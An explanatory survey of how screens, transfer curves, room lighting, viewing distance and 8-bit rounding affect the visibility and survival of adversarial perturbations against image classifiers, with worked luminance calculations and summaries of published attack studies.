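# How screens and viewing conditions affect the visibility of adversarial image perturbations

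## What does a budget of 8/255 measure, and what lies between the file and the eye?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong answer. With images, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. A classifier might label a photograph "horse" and the altered copy "truck", while a person sees the same horse in both. Researchers cap the size of the change, partly to keep it out of sight, and they write the cap in the units of the image file. The most familiar cap is 8/255. But a person sees the image as light from a screen, and the screen, the size of the image, the viewing distance and the room all affect how much of the pattern reaches the eye.

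Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions: the model labels the original image x correctly, it labels the altered image x̂ differently, and the distance between the two images, D(x, x̂), is no greater than a threshold ε. Only the last condition concerns the human viewer, because D and ε should be chosen so that any x̂ within the limit looks like x.

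### What the budget limits

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue channel. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (off) to 255 (fully on), called a code value. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 code values.

The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single code value:

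‖x − x′‖∞ = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|)

Most papers divide the code values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to eight code values in either direction. A channel that holds 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but one that holds 250 can rise only to 255, the highest value the file can store. Carlini and Wagner describe the limit as a "maximum budget" for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. Attackers use that freedom. For example, the fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack, works out which direction increases the classifier's loss for every pixel and shifts them all by ε.

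The L∞ norm also does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Raising every code value in a picture by eight makes the whole picture slightly lighter, while raising and lowering alternate pixels by eight adds a fine checkerboard pattern. Both perturbations use the same budget, but they look quite different to a viewer.

The budgets in common use have settled into a few round numbers. Most researchers report their results against a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, which scores defended classifiers under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through all 186 defended models on the leaderboard and found them in four tracks:

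| Images | Norm | Budget | Defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 (Euclidean distance) | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

ImageNet is a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the example settings that Croce and colleagues supply, the evaluation code resizes each photograph to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 by 224, and attacks that crop. The perturbation therefore has a 224-by-224 grid whatever the size of the original photograph.

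These budgets are more than enough to defeat an undefended network. On the same leaderboard, a standardly trained classifier gets 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right and 0.00% under attack at 8/255. A standard ImageNet classifier falls from 76.52% to 0.00% at 4/255. Researchers who want to prove robustness mathematically, rather than only test it against known attacks, often use smaller budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same paper uses budgets up to 0.3, or about 76 code values, which would be easy to see on any working screen.

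So the budgets do not all come with the same claim about visibility, although the idea that perturbations should be invisible appeared early. Carlini and Wagner, describing the fast gradient sign method, write that ε is "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable". They also warn that no distance metric perfectly measures what people find similar. Sharif and colleagues found mismatches in both directions. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32-by-32 image leaves it looking much the same, yet in their examples at least one code value changes by at least 87% of the full range. In their user studies, people also mistook some images within the usual limits for something else.

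### From stored numbers to light

Attack software computes pixel values as fractions, so saving the adversarial image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to a whole number. This rounding can erase changes smaller than one code value before anyone views the image.

The browser or image viewer then fits the image to some number of screen pixels, which can alter the perturbation before the screen displays it. One image pixel lands on exactly one screen pixel only if nothing rescales the picture, and phones and laptops with dense screens commonly do. A CIFAR-10 image shown at one-to-one is tiny on a modern monitor, so anyone who wants to see what it shows will enlarge it. The new pixels are filled in by interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each image pixel into a solid block, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend neighbouring pixels, which softens any pattern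 that alternates from one pixel to the next.

After resizing, the pixel values are rounded again to the levels that the screen's bit depth allows. A panel with 8 bits per channel has 256 levels for each colour. Some cheaper panels have fewer, and televisions for high-dynamic-range video typically accept 10-bit signals.

Only now does a number become light. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, a program that predicts whether people would notice the difference between two images or videos on a specified display, give a compact formula for this step. For ordinary content, and for each colour channel, it amounts to

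L = (L_peak − L_black) · E(V) + L_black + L_refl

where V is the stored value and E is the screen's transfer function, the curve that turns code values into a fraction of the light the screen can produce. For standard images E is the sRGB curve. It is not a straight line, so a step of eight code values adds a different amount of light in a dark region than in a bright one. L_peak is the most light the panel gives at its present brightness setting, and L_black is the little it leaks when the pixel is nominally off. The unit is the candela per square metre (cd/m²), the unit of luminance, which is the amount of visible light that a surface sends towards the viewer. To get the luminance of a whole pixel one adds up its three channels with unequal weights, green counting most and blue least.

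The last term, L_refl, is room light reflected off the screen. Mantiuk and colleagues compute it as the screen's reflectivity times the room's illumination in lux, divided by π, and give typical reflectivities of 0.01 to 0.05 for glossy screens and 0.005 to 0.015 for matt ones. The reflection adds the same amount of light to the perturbed and clean images, so the difference between them doesn't change, but the eye judges that difference against a higher light level.

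Vision scientists work more with contrast, the luminance difference relative to the surrounding luminance, than with the difference itself. Reflected light always lowers contrast. In a dark room, turning up the panel brightness multiplies the luminance of the perturbation and its surroundings by nearly the same factor, so the contrast hardly changes. In a sunlit room, a brighter panel restores some of the contrast lost to reflections. In either room, the eye also detects contrast better with more light, up to a point, so a dim screen can hide a pattern even where the contrast is unchanged.

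### From the screen to the eye

The visual angle of a pattern is the angle it spans at the eye, and it shrinks as the viewer steps back. For a screen, the usual measure is pixels per degree (ppd), the number of pixels that fit into one degree of visual angle. Mantiuk and colleagues calculate it from the width of the screen, the number of pixels across it, and the viewing distance. Dividing the screen's width by the pixel count gives the width w of one pixel. At distance d, that pixel spans an angle of 2·arctan(w / 2d), and the ppd is one degree divided by that angle. The formula treats the whole screen as straight ahead of the viewer, which is fine for a monitor but wrong for a headset close to the eyes. It also counts screen pixels, whereas the perturbation is defined on image pixels. If the viewer enlarges the image tenfold, each image pixel becomes ten times as wide, and only a tenth as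 many fit into a degree.

The fineness of a pattern is measured in cycles per degree (cpd), where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark stripe. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so a pixel grid can show at most half as many cycles per degree as it has pixels per degree. The checkerboard of alternating code values is at that limit, while a perturbation made of broad, smooth patches has most of its energy far below it.

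The visibility of a given contrast depends heavily on this fineness, and the contrast sensitivity function describes the relationship. Experimenters show people gratings of light and dark stripes and record the faintest contrast they can make out at each fineness; sensitivity is one divided by that contrast. For static patterns in ordinary indoor light, the curve peaks at a few cycles per degree, declines somewhat for very broad patterns and drops steeply for fine ones until even the highest contrast is invisible. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* puts this limit at 60 cpd. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured 18 observers and found an average limit of 94 ppd for black-and-white patterns, or 47 cpd. Some individuals reached 120 ppd, which matches the older figure of 60 cpd. Sensitivity to fine patterns falls partly for optical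 reasons, since light scatters inside the eye, the lens focuses imperfectly and the pupil diffracts light, and partly for neural ones, since the light-sensitive cells of the retina and the cells that pool their signals have a finite spacing. The curve also shifts with luminance and colour, and it describes an average observer looking at a plain background. Busy texture in a photograph hides patterns that the same person would see against a clear sky.

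A detection threshold is the pattern strength at which a person's share of correct answers reaches a rate the experimenter has chosen. Experiments find no sharp line between visible and invisible. Near the limit, the same person sees the same pattern on one trial and misses it on the next, and the share of correct answers rises gradually as the pattern gets stronger. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, a study of the limits of sharp vision, shows the usual procedure. Sixteen participants indicated which of four ways a letter E pointed, so someone who saw nothing would still have been right about one time in four. The experimenters fitted a curve to the percentage of correct answers over 100 trials and read the threshold off the curve.

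The viewers' task matters as much as their success rate. Viewers who see the clean and perturbed images alternate quickly on the same spot will catch changes that nobody would notice in the perturbed image alone. Sharif and colleagues asked people to name the object, which is a different test because a viewer can see the noise clearly and still recognise a frog. "Undetectable at 8/255" has a definite meaning only when the task and the required success rate are specified.

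Even with the task fixed, the file does not determine what reaches the viewer's eye. One person may view a perturbed CIFAR-10 image enlarged to the height of a monitor in a dim office, while another views it as a thumbnail on a phone in the sun. The budget is 8/255 in both cases, but the patterns they see differ in contrast, luminance and cycles per degree, which the contrast sensitivity function depends on.

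Hammou, Krasula and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming across viewing conditions*, measured this kind of effect with compressed video. Viewers watched two 55-inch televisions of the same model from 1.1 or 2.2 metres, which gives 60 or 120 pixels per degree (ppd). The videos played either at full luminance, 51 cd/m² on average, or dimmed to 5.6 cd/m² to imitate a power-saving screen. Viewers found the compression damage less visible from further away and on the dimmer picture, although the compressed file and its numerical distance from the original were the same in all four conditions. Compression damage looks different from adversarial noise, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an attack at 8/255.

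## How much does the light change when a code value changes by eight?

The change in light depends on the starting code value and on how much other light is leaving the screen. The simplest case is an attack that adds eight to the red, green and blue values of a grey patch, where all three are equal. The patch's luminance follows the transfer function directly, so we can calculate the change without weighting the channels separately.

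### The sRGB curve

To turn a code value into light, divide it by 255 to get V, then apply

E(V) = V / 12.92, if V ≤ 0.04045

E(V) = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if V > 0.04045

E runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. *How to interpret the sRGB color space*, a technical note for people who write colour profiles, also gives the reverse formula, which turns light into code values: V = 12.92·E up to E = 0.0031308, and V = 1.055·E^(1/2.4) − 0.055 above that. The straight segment covers only code values 0 to 10. It is needed because a pure power curve is almost flat near black, and software that converts back and forth in 8 bits would lose the darkest shades. The International Electrotechnical Commission's 1997 draft of the standard, *Colour Management in Multimedia Systems*, put the join at V = 0.03928 instead of 0.04045, and some software still uses that number. No 8-bit code value falls between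 the two, so the choice makes no difference here.

The sRGB curve suits the eye, which does not see equal steps of light as equal steps of brightness. Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, the original sRGB proposal from Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, that a file storing light in direct proportion would put a mid-level grey at code value 46. That would leave too few levels for the darker shades, and viewers would see bands. sRGB puts the same grey at about 118. Equal steps of code value therefore look more nearly equal than equal steps of light would, which gives a perturbation budget in code values a rough perceptual basis.

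The same eight-value step still changes the light by very different amounts depending on where it starts. Going from code value 16 to 24 raises E by 76%, from 0.0052 to 0.0091. The rise is 14% from 128 to 136 and 8% from 240 to 248. The absolute increase is larger at higher code values, and the step from 240 adds 17 times as much light as the step from 16.

### Adding the screen and the room

Those percentages assume a screen whose black gives off nothing, in a room with no other light. The display equation that Mantiuk and colleagues use puts the rest back in:

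L = (L_peak − L_black) · E(V) + L_black + L_refl

L_refl = k · E_amb / π

The three terms of L are the image, the panel's leakage and the reflected room light. Here k is the screen's reflectivity and E_amb is the room's illumination in lux. A matt surface spreads its reflection over every direction in front of it, so dividing by π gives the part that goes towards one viewer. The formula leaves out mirror-like reflections of lamps or windows in a glossy screen.

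Suppose a monitor has a white of 200 cd/m², a black of 0.2 cd/m² and a reflectivity of 1%, and stands in an office lit at 500 lux. The screen reflects 0.01 × 500 / π, or 1.59 cd/m². Code value 16 then gives 199.8 × 0.00518 + 0.2 + 1.59 = 2.83 cd/m², and code value 24 gives 3.62 cd/m². Luminance therefore rises by 28%, compared with 76% for the curve alone.

The same calculation for other greys gives the following, with the same monitor in a perfectly dark room for comparison.

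| Code value | Light added (cd/m²) | Rise, curve alone | Rise, dark room | Rise, 500 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 8 | 0.49 | undefined | 242.6% | 27.1% |
| 16 → 24 | 0.79 | 76.3% | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| 64 → 72 | 2.70 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| 128 → 136 | 6.06 | 14.1% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| 192 → 200 | 10.08 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| 240 → 248 | 13.45 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

Leakage and reflection add the same 1.79 cd/m² to every patch. That is more than the image itself contributes at code value 16, but small compared with the 43 cd/m² at code value 128. This added light therefore mostly affects the dark parts of a picture, and a calculation for mid-grey can ignore it.

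A glossier screen can reverse the ranking. At 5% reflectivity, the top of the range that Mantiuk and colleagues give for glossy screens, the reflection in the same office is about 8 cd/m². The step at 16 then raises the luminance by only 8.6%, less than the 11.8% for the step at 128. Stokes and colleagues reported that older and cheaper monitors of their day could reflect up to 20% of the room light. At 20%, the step at 16 would raise the luminance by 2.4%.

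The sRGB standard specifies viewing conditions, although few people view images in them. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry in its registry of colour encodings lists a white of 80 cd/m², a black of 0.2 cd/m² and a room at 64 lux. Under those conditions, raising the code value from 16 to 24 increases the luminance by 51%. Stokes and colleagues thought a typical home or office was nearer 200 lux, and put the stray light at 5% of white, or 4 cd/m². The same step would then increase the luminance by about 7%. They kept the dimmer room as the reference because allowing for that much stray light was impractical.

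An adversarial perturbation usually raises some pixels and lowers others, so a change of eight can push two pixels 16 code values apart. The usual measure for a checkerboard that alternates between eight above and eight below is Michelson contrast, which is the difference in light between the bright and dark squares divided by their sum. Around code value 128, the squares hold 120 and 136, and the contrast is 13.5% by the curve alone and 12.9% in the office. Around 16, it is 58% by the curve alone and 23% in the office.

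The checkerboard also raises the average light, because the curve bends upwards and a step up from 16 adds more light than a step down removes. Someone too far away to see the squares would see a patch 12% lighter than the original by the curve alone, and 4% lighter in the office. At mid-grey the shift is only about half a percent. A perturbation that averages exactly zero in the file can therefore still lighten the shadows on the screen.

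### Which curve does the screen follow?

A real screen may not follow the sRGB formula. In *sRGB piece-wise EOTF vs pure gamma*, a forum thread among film-colour specialists, Daniele quotes the final text of the standard, which contains two curves. The reference display is a cathode-ray tube with a simple power curve of 2.2, while the encoding uses the two-part sRGB formula. The standard's drafters knew the two did not match, but judged that the advantages for encoding outweighed this. Engineers still argue over which curve a monitor should reproduce, and manufacturers have shipped both. According to Microsoft, ordinary Windows desktop colour assumes the sRGB formula rather than a 2.2 power curve.

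Hewlett-Packard's tests of computer monitors in the 1990s, which Stokes and colleagues summarise, found an average exponent of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At mid-grey, a step of eight raises the light by 12.9% if the exponent is 2.0 and by 15.7% if it is 2.4.

Television has its own curve. ITU's *Reference electro-optical transfer function for flat panel displays* (2011), from the International Telecommunication Union, sets an exponent of 2.4 for studio monitors, in the form

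L = a · (max(V + b, 0))^2.4

where a sets the gain and b lifts the black. The values of a and b make V = 0 come out at the panel's black level and V = 1 at its white. On a panel with a perfect black, b is zero and the formula becomes a plain power of 2.4. That curve is for dark rooms. *Gamma in studio and CE*, a short note on the practice, describes studios mastering films at 100 cd/m² with about 1 lux of room light, while televisions at home show white at 320 or 400 cd/m² in something like 100 lux and measure close to 2.2.

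This is how the candidates compare on the 200 cd/m² monitor in the 500-lux office.

| Curve | 16 → 24, curve alone | 16 → 24, office | 128 → 136, office | 0 → 8, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sRGB formula | 76.3% | 27.9% | 13.5% | 27.1% |
| Power of 2.2 | 144.0% | 29.0% | 13.7% | 5.5% |
| Power of 2.4 | 164.6% | 20.9% | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| Television formula, black at 0.2 cd/m² | – | 30.2% | 13.4% | 19.6% |

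Calculated from the curve alone, the relative step at code value 16 is twice as large under a 2.2 exponent as under sRGB. Room light removes nearly all of that difference, because most of the light at 16 then comes from reflection and leakage under either curve. The curves still differ at pure black, where a perturbation of eight adds about five times as much light under sRGB as under a 2.2 exponent, even in the office. Xaver (2025), in *On brightness, and calibrating your displays*, a post by a developer who works on display handling for the KDE Plasma desktop, gives code value 1 as 0.0003035 of full white by the sRGB formula and about 0.0000051 by a power of 2.2, a ratio of 60. The choice of curve will seldom matter for photographs with ordinary lighting. It would matter for MNIST, where most of the image is pure black, but the perturbation budgets there are so large that the calculation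 is unnecessary.

### Red, green and blue

For sRGB primaries, the three channels add up to a pixel's luminance as follows:

Y = 0.2126·R + 0.7152·G + 0.0722·B

where R, G and B are amounts of light, after the transfer function, and not code values. The three weights add up to one, which is why the grey patch needed only one calculation.

The L∞ budget applies equally to all three channels, regardless of these weights. Raising only the green channel of a mid-grey pixel by eight increases its luminance by 10%, compared with 3% for red and 1% for blue, although all three changes have the same L∞ norm. If red and blue go up by eight while green goes down by eight, luminance falls by about 5% and the pixel turns slightly purple. An attacker could also keep luminance nearly constant. Moving a pixel from (128, 128, 128) to (136, 126, 120) uses the whole 8/255 budget in two channels but changes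 luminance by only 0.3% and adds a faint warm tint.

The fast gradient sign method raises or lowers each colour channel separately, so its noise mixes grey and coloured changes. On smooth areas this looks like coloured speckle, which Ho and Wookey (2020) call "rainbow snow" in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*.

People notice changes in brightness more readily than changes in colour, so Ho and Wookey tried to hide an attack by keeping brightness constant. They tested 100 CIFAR-10 images and judged the results themselves. Their first version split the attack's gradients into one brightness component and two colour components and deleted the brightness component, but it generally failed to fool the classifier. The second version changed only pixels whose three channels would move in different directions. It fooled the classifier, but the images looked worse than with the ordinary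 attack. The opposite rule worked better on some images. It changed only pixels whose channels all moved the same way, and only where the picture already had fine detail.

This is weak evidence about colour, because two people judged their own images and, as they admit, the rule for keeping brightness constant ignored green's greater contribution to brightness, so brightness did vary. But vision research supports the same conclusion. Mantiuk and colleagues fitted a model to people's judgements and found that colour variation in a picture strongly hides brightness patterns, while brightness variation hardly hides colour patterns. Most of the texture in photographs is variation in brightness, so an attacker who replaces a brightness change with a colour change may lose the masking that grass or gravel would have provided.

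### Why a 76% step can be harder to see than a 14% step

The percentages above are contrasts, and whether they are visible also depends on the smallest contrast the eye can detect at that light level. In good light, the smallest detectable luminance difference is a roughly fixed fraction of the background luminance, which is known as Weber's law. In dimmer light this fraction grows, because fewer photons reach the retina and their random variation hides small differences. The required contrast is then usually approximated by the de Vries–Rose law, as proportional to one over the square root of the luminance.

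In the office example, the patch at code value 16 has a luminance of 2.8 cd/m² and the patch at 128 has 45 cd/m². If the square-root rule held over that whole range, the darker patch would need four times as much contrast for the step to be equally visible. It has only about twice as much, 28% against 13.5%, so the step would be harder to see there. The same is true in the dark room, where the darker patch has 4.6 times the contrast but would need 5.9 times. Under Weber's law, both patches would need the same contrast, so the step would be much easier to see in the darker patch in both rooms. Real observers fall somewhere between the two rules, depending on the pattern. The square-root rule applies up to higher luminances for fine patterns than for coarse ones, so pixel-sized noise is likely to fade in dark areas sooner than broad blotches.

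Bright surroundings make a change in the dark patch even harder to see. Light from a window or a white sky in the picture scatters inside the eye and lowers contrast in the darker parts of the image, much as room light reflecting off the screen does.

Some attack papers try to build these effects in. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, an attack that chooses pixels partly by how visible a change to them would be, use a curve for the smallest noticeable change at each grey level:

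T(I) = 17 · (1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I ≤ 127

T(I) = 3 · (I − 127) / 128 + 3, if I > 127

T is in code values, and I is the largest value among the pixel and its eight neighbours. Liu and colleagues call I luminance, but it is on the file's 0 to 255 scale. The threshold is 20 at black, 14 at code value 16, 3 at 127, where it is lowest, and 6 at white. Taken literally, the curve implies that a change of eight is noticeable only from grey level 64 upwards. A change of four, the usual ImageNet budget, is noticeable only between 113 and 169.

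Liu and colleagues do not give a display, room or viewing distance for the curve. Because its only input is a code value, it must assume one particular set of conditions, and converting its thresholds to light gives some idea of which. On an sRGB screen, the thresholds from mid-grey to white are all between 5.2% and 5.4% of the background luminance, so the upper half of the curve follows Weber's law. In the shadows, the threshold is close to a fixed amount of light. On the 200 cd/m² monitor, it is 1.4 cd/m² at black and 1.6 cd/m² at code value 16. One would expect this if a constant background, from a lit room or a panel that leaks light, set the eye's threshold there.

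The curve fits an ordinary monitor in a moderately lit room, but it fits a dark room badly. With the lights off, the 14 code values that the curve allows at grey level 16 would more than double the luminance of the patch, and people would almost certainly notice that on a patch of any size. The 5% threshold in the upper half also looks too high for coarse patterns, since people can detect a broad grating in good light at well under 1% contrast. It is more plausible for isolated pixels, which are what GreedyFool changes. Liu and colleagues combine the curve with channel weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which come from an older television standard. They apply these weights directly to code values, which gives green less weight than the sRGB weights for light do.

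### Brightness, HDR and night modes

A viewer can change how much light each code value produces without editing the file, and usually doesn't think of this as changing the image.

The brightness control is the most common case. As Xaver notes, people set it to whatever is comfortable, high outdoors and low in the evening, so almost nobody's screen is at the 80 cd/m² in the sRGB standard. In KDE Plasma, the brightness slider multiplies the light of every pixel by the same factor, so dimming lowers contrast only in a lit room. If the 200 cd/m² monitor is dimmed to 50 cd/m² and its black level drops in proportion, the step at code value 16 in the 500-lux office shrinks from 28% to 10%, and the step at 128 shrinks from 13.5% to 12%. Dimming also reduces the light reaching the eye, which presumably helped to hide the compression damage in Hammou and colleagues' television study.

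High-dynamic-range (HDR) modes replace the curve. With HDR on, Windows converts ordinary programs' pixels with the sRGB formula, then multiplies the result by 80 cd/m² and by a factor that the user sets with a slider, according to another contributor to *sRGB piece-wise EOTF vs pure gamma*. On a panel that follows a power of 2.2 in its normal mode, turning HDR on lightens the shadows. With white at 200 cd/m², the image light at code value 16 goes from 0.45 to 1.04 cd/m². In a dark room, adding eight then raises the light by 64% instead of 100%, although the amount of added light is slightly larger. Xaver describes the result as washed out. Intel's support page *After Enabling HDR in Windows, the Colors Are Washed Out* reports weaker colours and sometimes a dimmer picture on some displays. Weaker colours would also weaken the coloured part of a perturbation.

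Night modes change the balance between the colour channels. *Blue Light Filters on Monitors*, a set of measurements on several monitors, found that these modes reduce blue light and sometimes also raise red. LEDinside's *The Effectiveness of Apple’s iPad Night Shift Application* reports a laboratory study in which the warmest Night Shift setting on an iPad measured 2837 K, about the colour of an incandescent bulb, compared with close to 6500 K for sRGB white. Halving blue darkens white by less than 4%, because blue contributes little to luminance, so a grey perturbation looks much as before. It also halves the light that a blue-channel change adds, but the blue around the change is halved too, so the contrast in blue stays the same. Extra red affects luminance more, since it raises the red channel's share of the total above the 21% it has under sRGB.

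## Can a file or a screen reproduce a very small perturbation?

The best-known picture of an adversarial attack shows a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after faint noise is added. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method. The attack moved every input value of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, up or down by ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues do not give the scale of those inputs, and the size of the change in code values depends on it.

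The panda example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses an ε of .007. The caption equates this with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. That fits inputs scaled from −1 to 1, where one code value is 0.0078, truncated to .007 in the caption, and ε is about 0.9 code values. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, one code value is 1/255, or 0.0039, and ε is about 1.8 code values. The attack probably changed the panda by about one code value everywhere, a quarter of today's usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

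Other networks use other scales. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan et al., 2019), which studies what happens to attacks when software saves their results as ordinary images, lists three conversions found in common ImageNet code. The same ε corresponds to a different size of perturbation under each.

| Network input for code value i | ε = 0.007 in code values | ε = 0.031 in code values |
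|---|---|---|
| i/255 − 0.5 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | 0.9 | 4 |
| i − average of the training images | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The first row gives the same results as a 0 to 1 scale because only the width of the range matters. Reading "ε = 0.031" as 8/255 would be wrong by a factor of two in the second row and 255 in the third.

### A budget smaller than one code value

Goodfellow and colleagues chose a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Such an image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small for the camera or the file to record. They therefore justified the L∞ norm by the precision of the storage rather than by human eyesight.

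"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains why a classifier responds to such small changes. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A 224-by-224 colour image has n = 150,528 inputs. Changing each by one code value, or 1/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, adds about 590·m, as much as changing 590 inputs with average-sized weights from black to white.

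The sum works equally well for changes of a tenth of a code value, but saving the image as an 8-bit file erases them, so a classifier that opens the file will not respond to them either. Strictly, no change to an 8-bit image fits within an L∞ budget below 1/255. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks whose weights take only two values, uses a budget of 0.003 on ImageNet because the usual 0.03 reduced accuracy to zero. If those figures are on the 0 to 1 scale, 0.003 is 0.77 of a code value, and only the original image meets the limit when saved in 8 bits.

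### What rounding does to the numbers

The original image's pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the attacked image to the nearest whole numbers has the same effect as rounding the perturbation.

| Original | After the attack | Change | Saved value | Saved change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.3 | +0.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 101 | 100.6 | −0.4 | 101 | 0 |
| 118 | 118.6 | +0.6 | 119 | +1 |
| 119 | 118.2 | −0.8 | 118 | −1 |

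Rounding to whole code values removes the two changes smaller than half a code value and increases the other two to 1. This raises the L∞ norm from 0.8 to 1 code value and the L2 (Euclidean) norm from 1.12 to 1.41. Rounding would have reduced a change of 1.3 to 1.

Rounding affects the fast gradient sign method especially strongly, because it changes every value by the same amount. At ε = 0.4 code values, the saved file is identical to the original. At 0.6, every value moves by 1, so the perturbation is two-thirds larger than the attacker intended. Some software drops the decimals instead of rounding, so a rise of 0.9 disappears and a fall of 0.1 becomes a fall of 1, which makes the picture slightly darker.

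Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, worked out what to expect when the changes vary from pixel to pixel. They treated the perturbation as a vector of length ρ pointing in a random direction, with n values. When the changes are large compared with one code value, the rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and have a mean square of 1/12, so the expected squared length after rounding is

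E(D²) = ρ² + n/12

For a typical change of eight code values, the 1/12 that rounding adds to the mean squared change is negligible next to 64. The formula fails for small changes. On images of 299 by 299 pixels, rounding shrinks the perturbation once the mean squared change, ρ²/n, is below 0.08, a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 code values. Under the same model, a root-mean-square change of 0.2 leaves about 1.2% of the values altered after saving. At 0.1, most likely none of the 268,203 values would be altered.

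If an attack stays within a budget that is a whole number of code values, such as 8/255, rounding cannot push it outside. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 code values, so a change of the full budget rounds up to 8 and exceeds it. Bu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind on MNIST, where a fast gradient sign attack at 0.3, or 76.5 code values, succeeded on 98.61% of 10,000 digits before rounding and 98.58% after. The gap disappeared when they set the budget to 76/255.

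### How many attacks survive being saved

Carlini and Wagner were among the few early researchers to deal with rounding. Their attacks search over continuous pixel values from 0 to 1, then multiply by 255 and round, which they say weakens the attack slightly. If a rounded image no longer fools the classifier, they change one pixel value at a time until it does. This repair never failed for their attacks. All the success rates they report are for rounded images.

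Bu and colleagues found that few others had taken this care. Reading 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples, they found that 34 worked with continuous values and 29 of those did not take rounding into account. They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings and compared success before and after conversion to whole numbers. For ImageNet they took 100 photographs from 100 random classes, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some success, and eight lost more than half. These are some of the ImageNet results:

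| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (repeated gradient-sign steps) | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, and Bu and colleagues warn against ranking them by these figures, but the comparison within each row is sound. BIM kept its success because it changes pixels by whole code values. Foolbox, another toolkit, follows BIM with a search for the smallest change that still fools the network, and that version lost 90% of its successes when Bu and colleagues ran it. Such a search stops just past the point where the label changes, so rounding is often enough to change it back.

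The last row seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner because the default tool leaves out their repair step. When Bu and colleagues included the step on MNIST, success after rounding rose sharply without larger perturbations. For nine other test tools they could only adjust the settings, for example to make the attacks overshoot. This helped three of them but required bigger changes to the image or more queries to the network. The published perturbation sizes for such attacks therefore understate how much an attacker must change a file.

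Bu and colleagues also built an attack that searches whole-number changes from the start, and it succeeded on close to 100% of images. In their example, changes of up to 20 code values, five times the usual ImageNet budget, cause a flamingo to be classified as a "hook". They call the result visually indistinguishable from the original but do not mention a screen.

### Rounding that keeps the attack working

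Bonnet and colleagues' remedy is to choose the direction of rounding for each value. Suppose the attack wants to change a value by u, which is not a whole number. The file can hold the whole number just below u or the one just above it. Each option leaves a rounding error q, and the method picks the one with the lower

(u + q)² + λ·g·q

The first term is the squared size of the final change. In the second, g is the slope of the classifier's loss at that pixel, which indicates whether rounding up or down helps to fool the classifier. With λ = 0, every value rounds towards the original and any change smaller than 1 disappears. With a very large λ, every value rounds in whichever direction helps the attack. The program searches for the smallest λ at which the image still fools the classifier. On ImageNet, this search took at most 18 runs of the classifier per image.

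Bonnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Against ResNet-18, a standard network, ordinary rounding made all four attacks ineffective when the perturbations were small. Their rounding kept three of the attacks almost as strong as before and improved the fourth, the fast gradient sign method, by about ten percentage points at a root-mean-square change of 0.4. Against the deeper ResNet-50, the fast gradient sign method passed 90% success at a change of 0.5. In a whole-number image, a change of 0.5 can mean that a quarter of the values moved by one step and the rest stayed the same.

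Rounding can undo large perturbations too. Bonnet and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist such attacks. After ordinary rounding, the network correctly classified an altered image of a street sign with a root-mean-square change of 7.16. Their method produced a version with a change of 6.91 that the network classified as a doormat. They describe the noise on the images made to fool this network as clearly visible, so a perturbation that rounding undoes is not necessarily hard to see.

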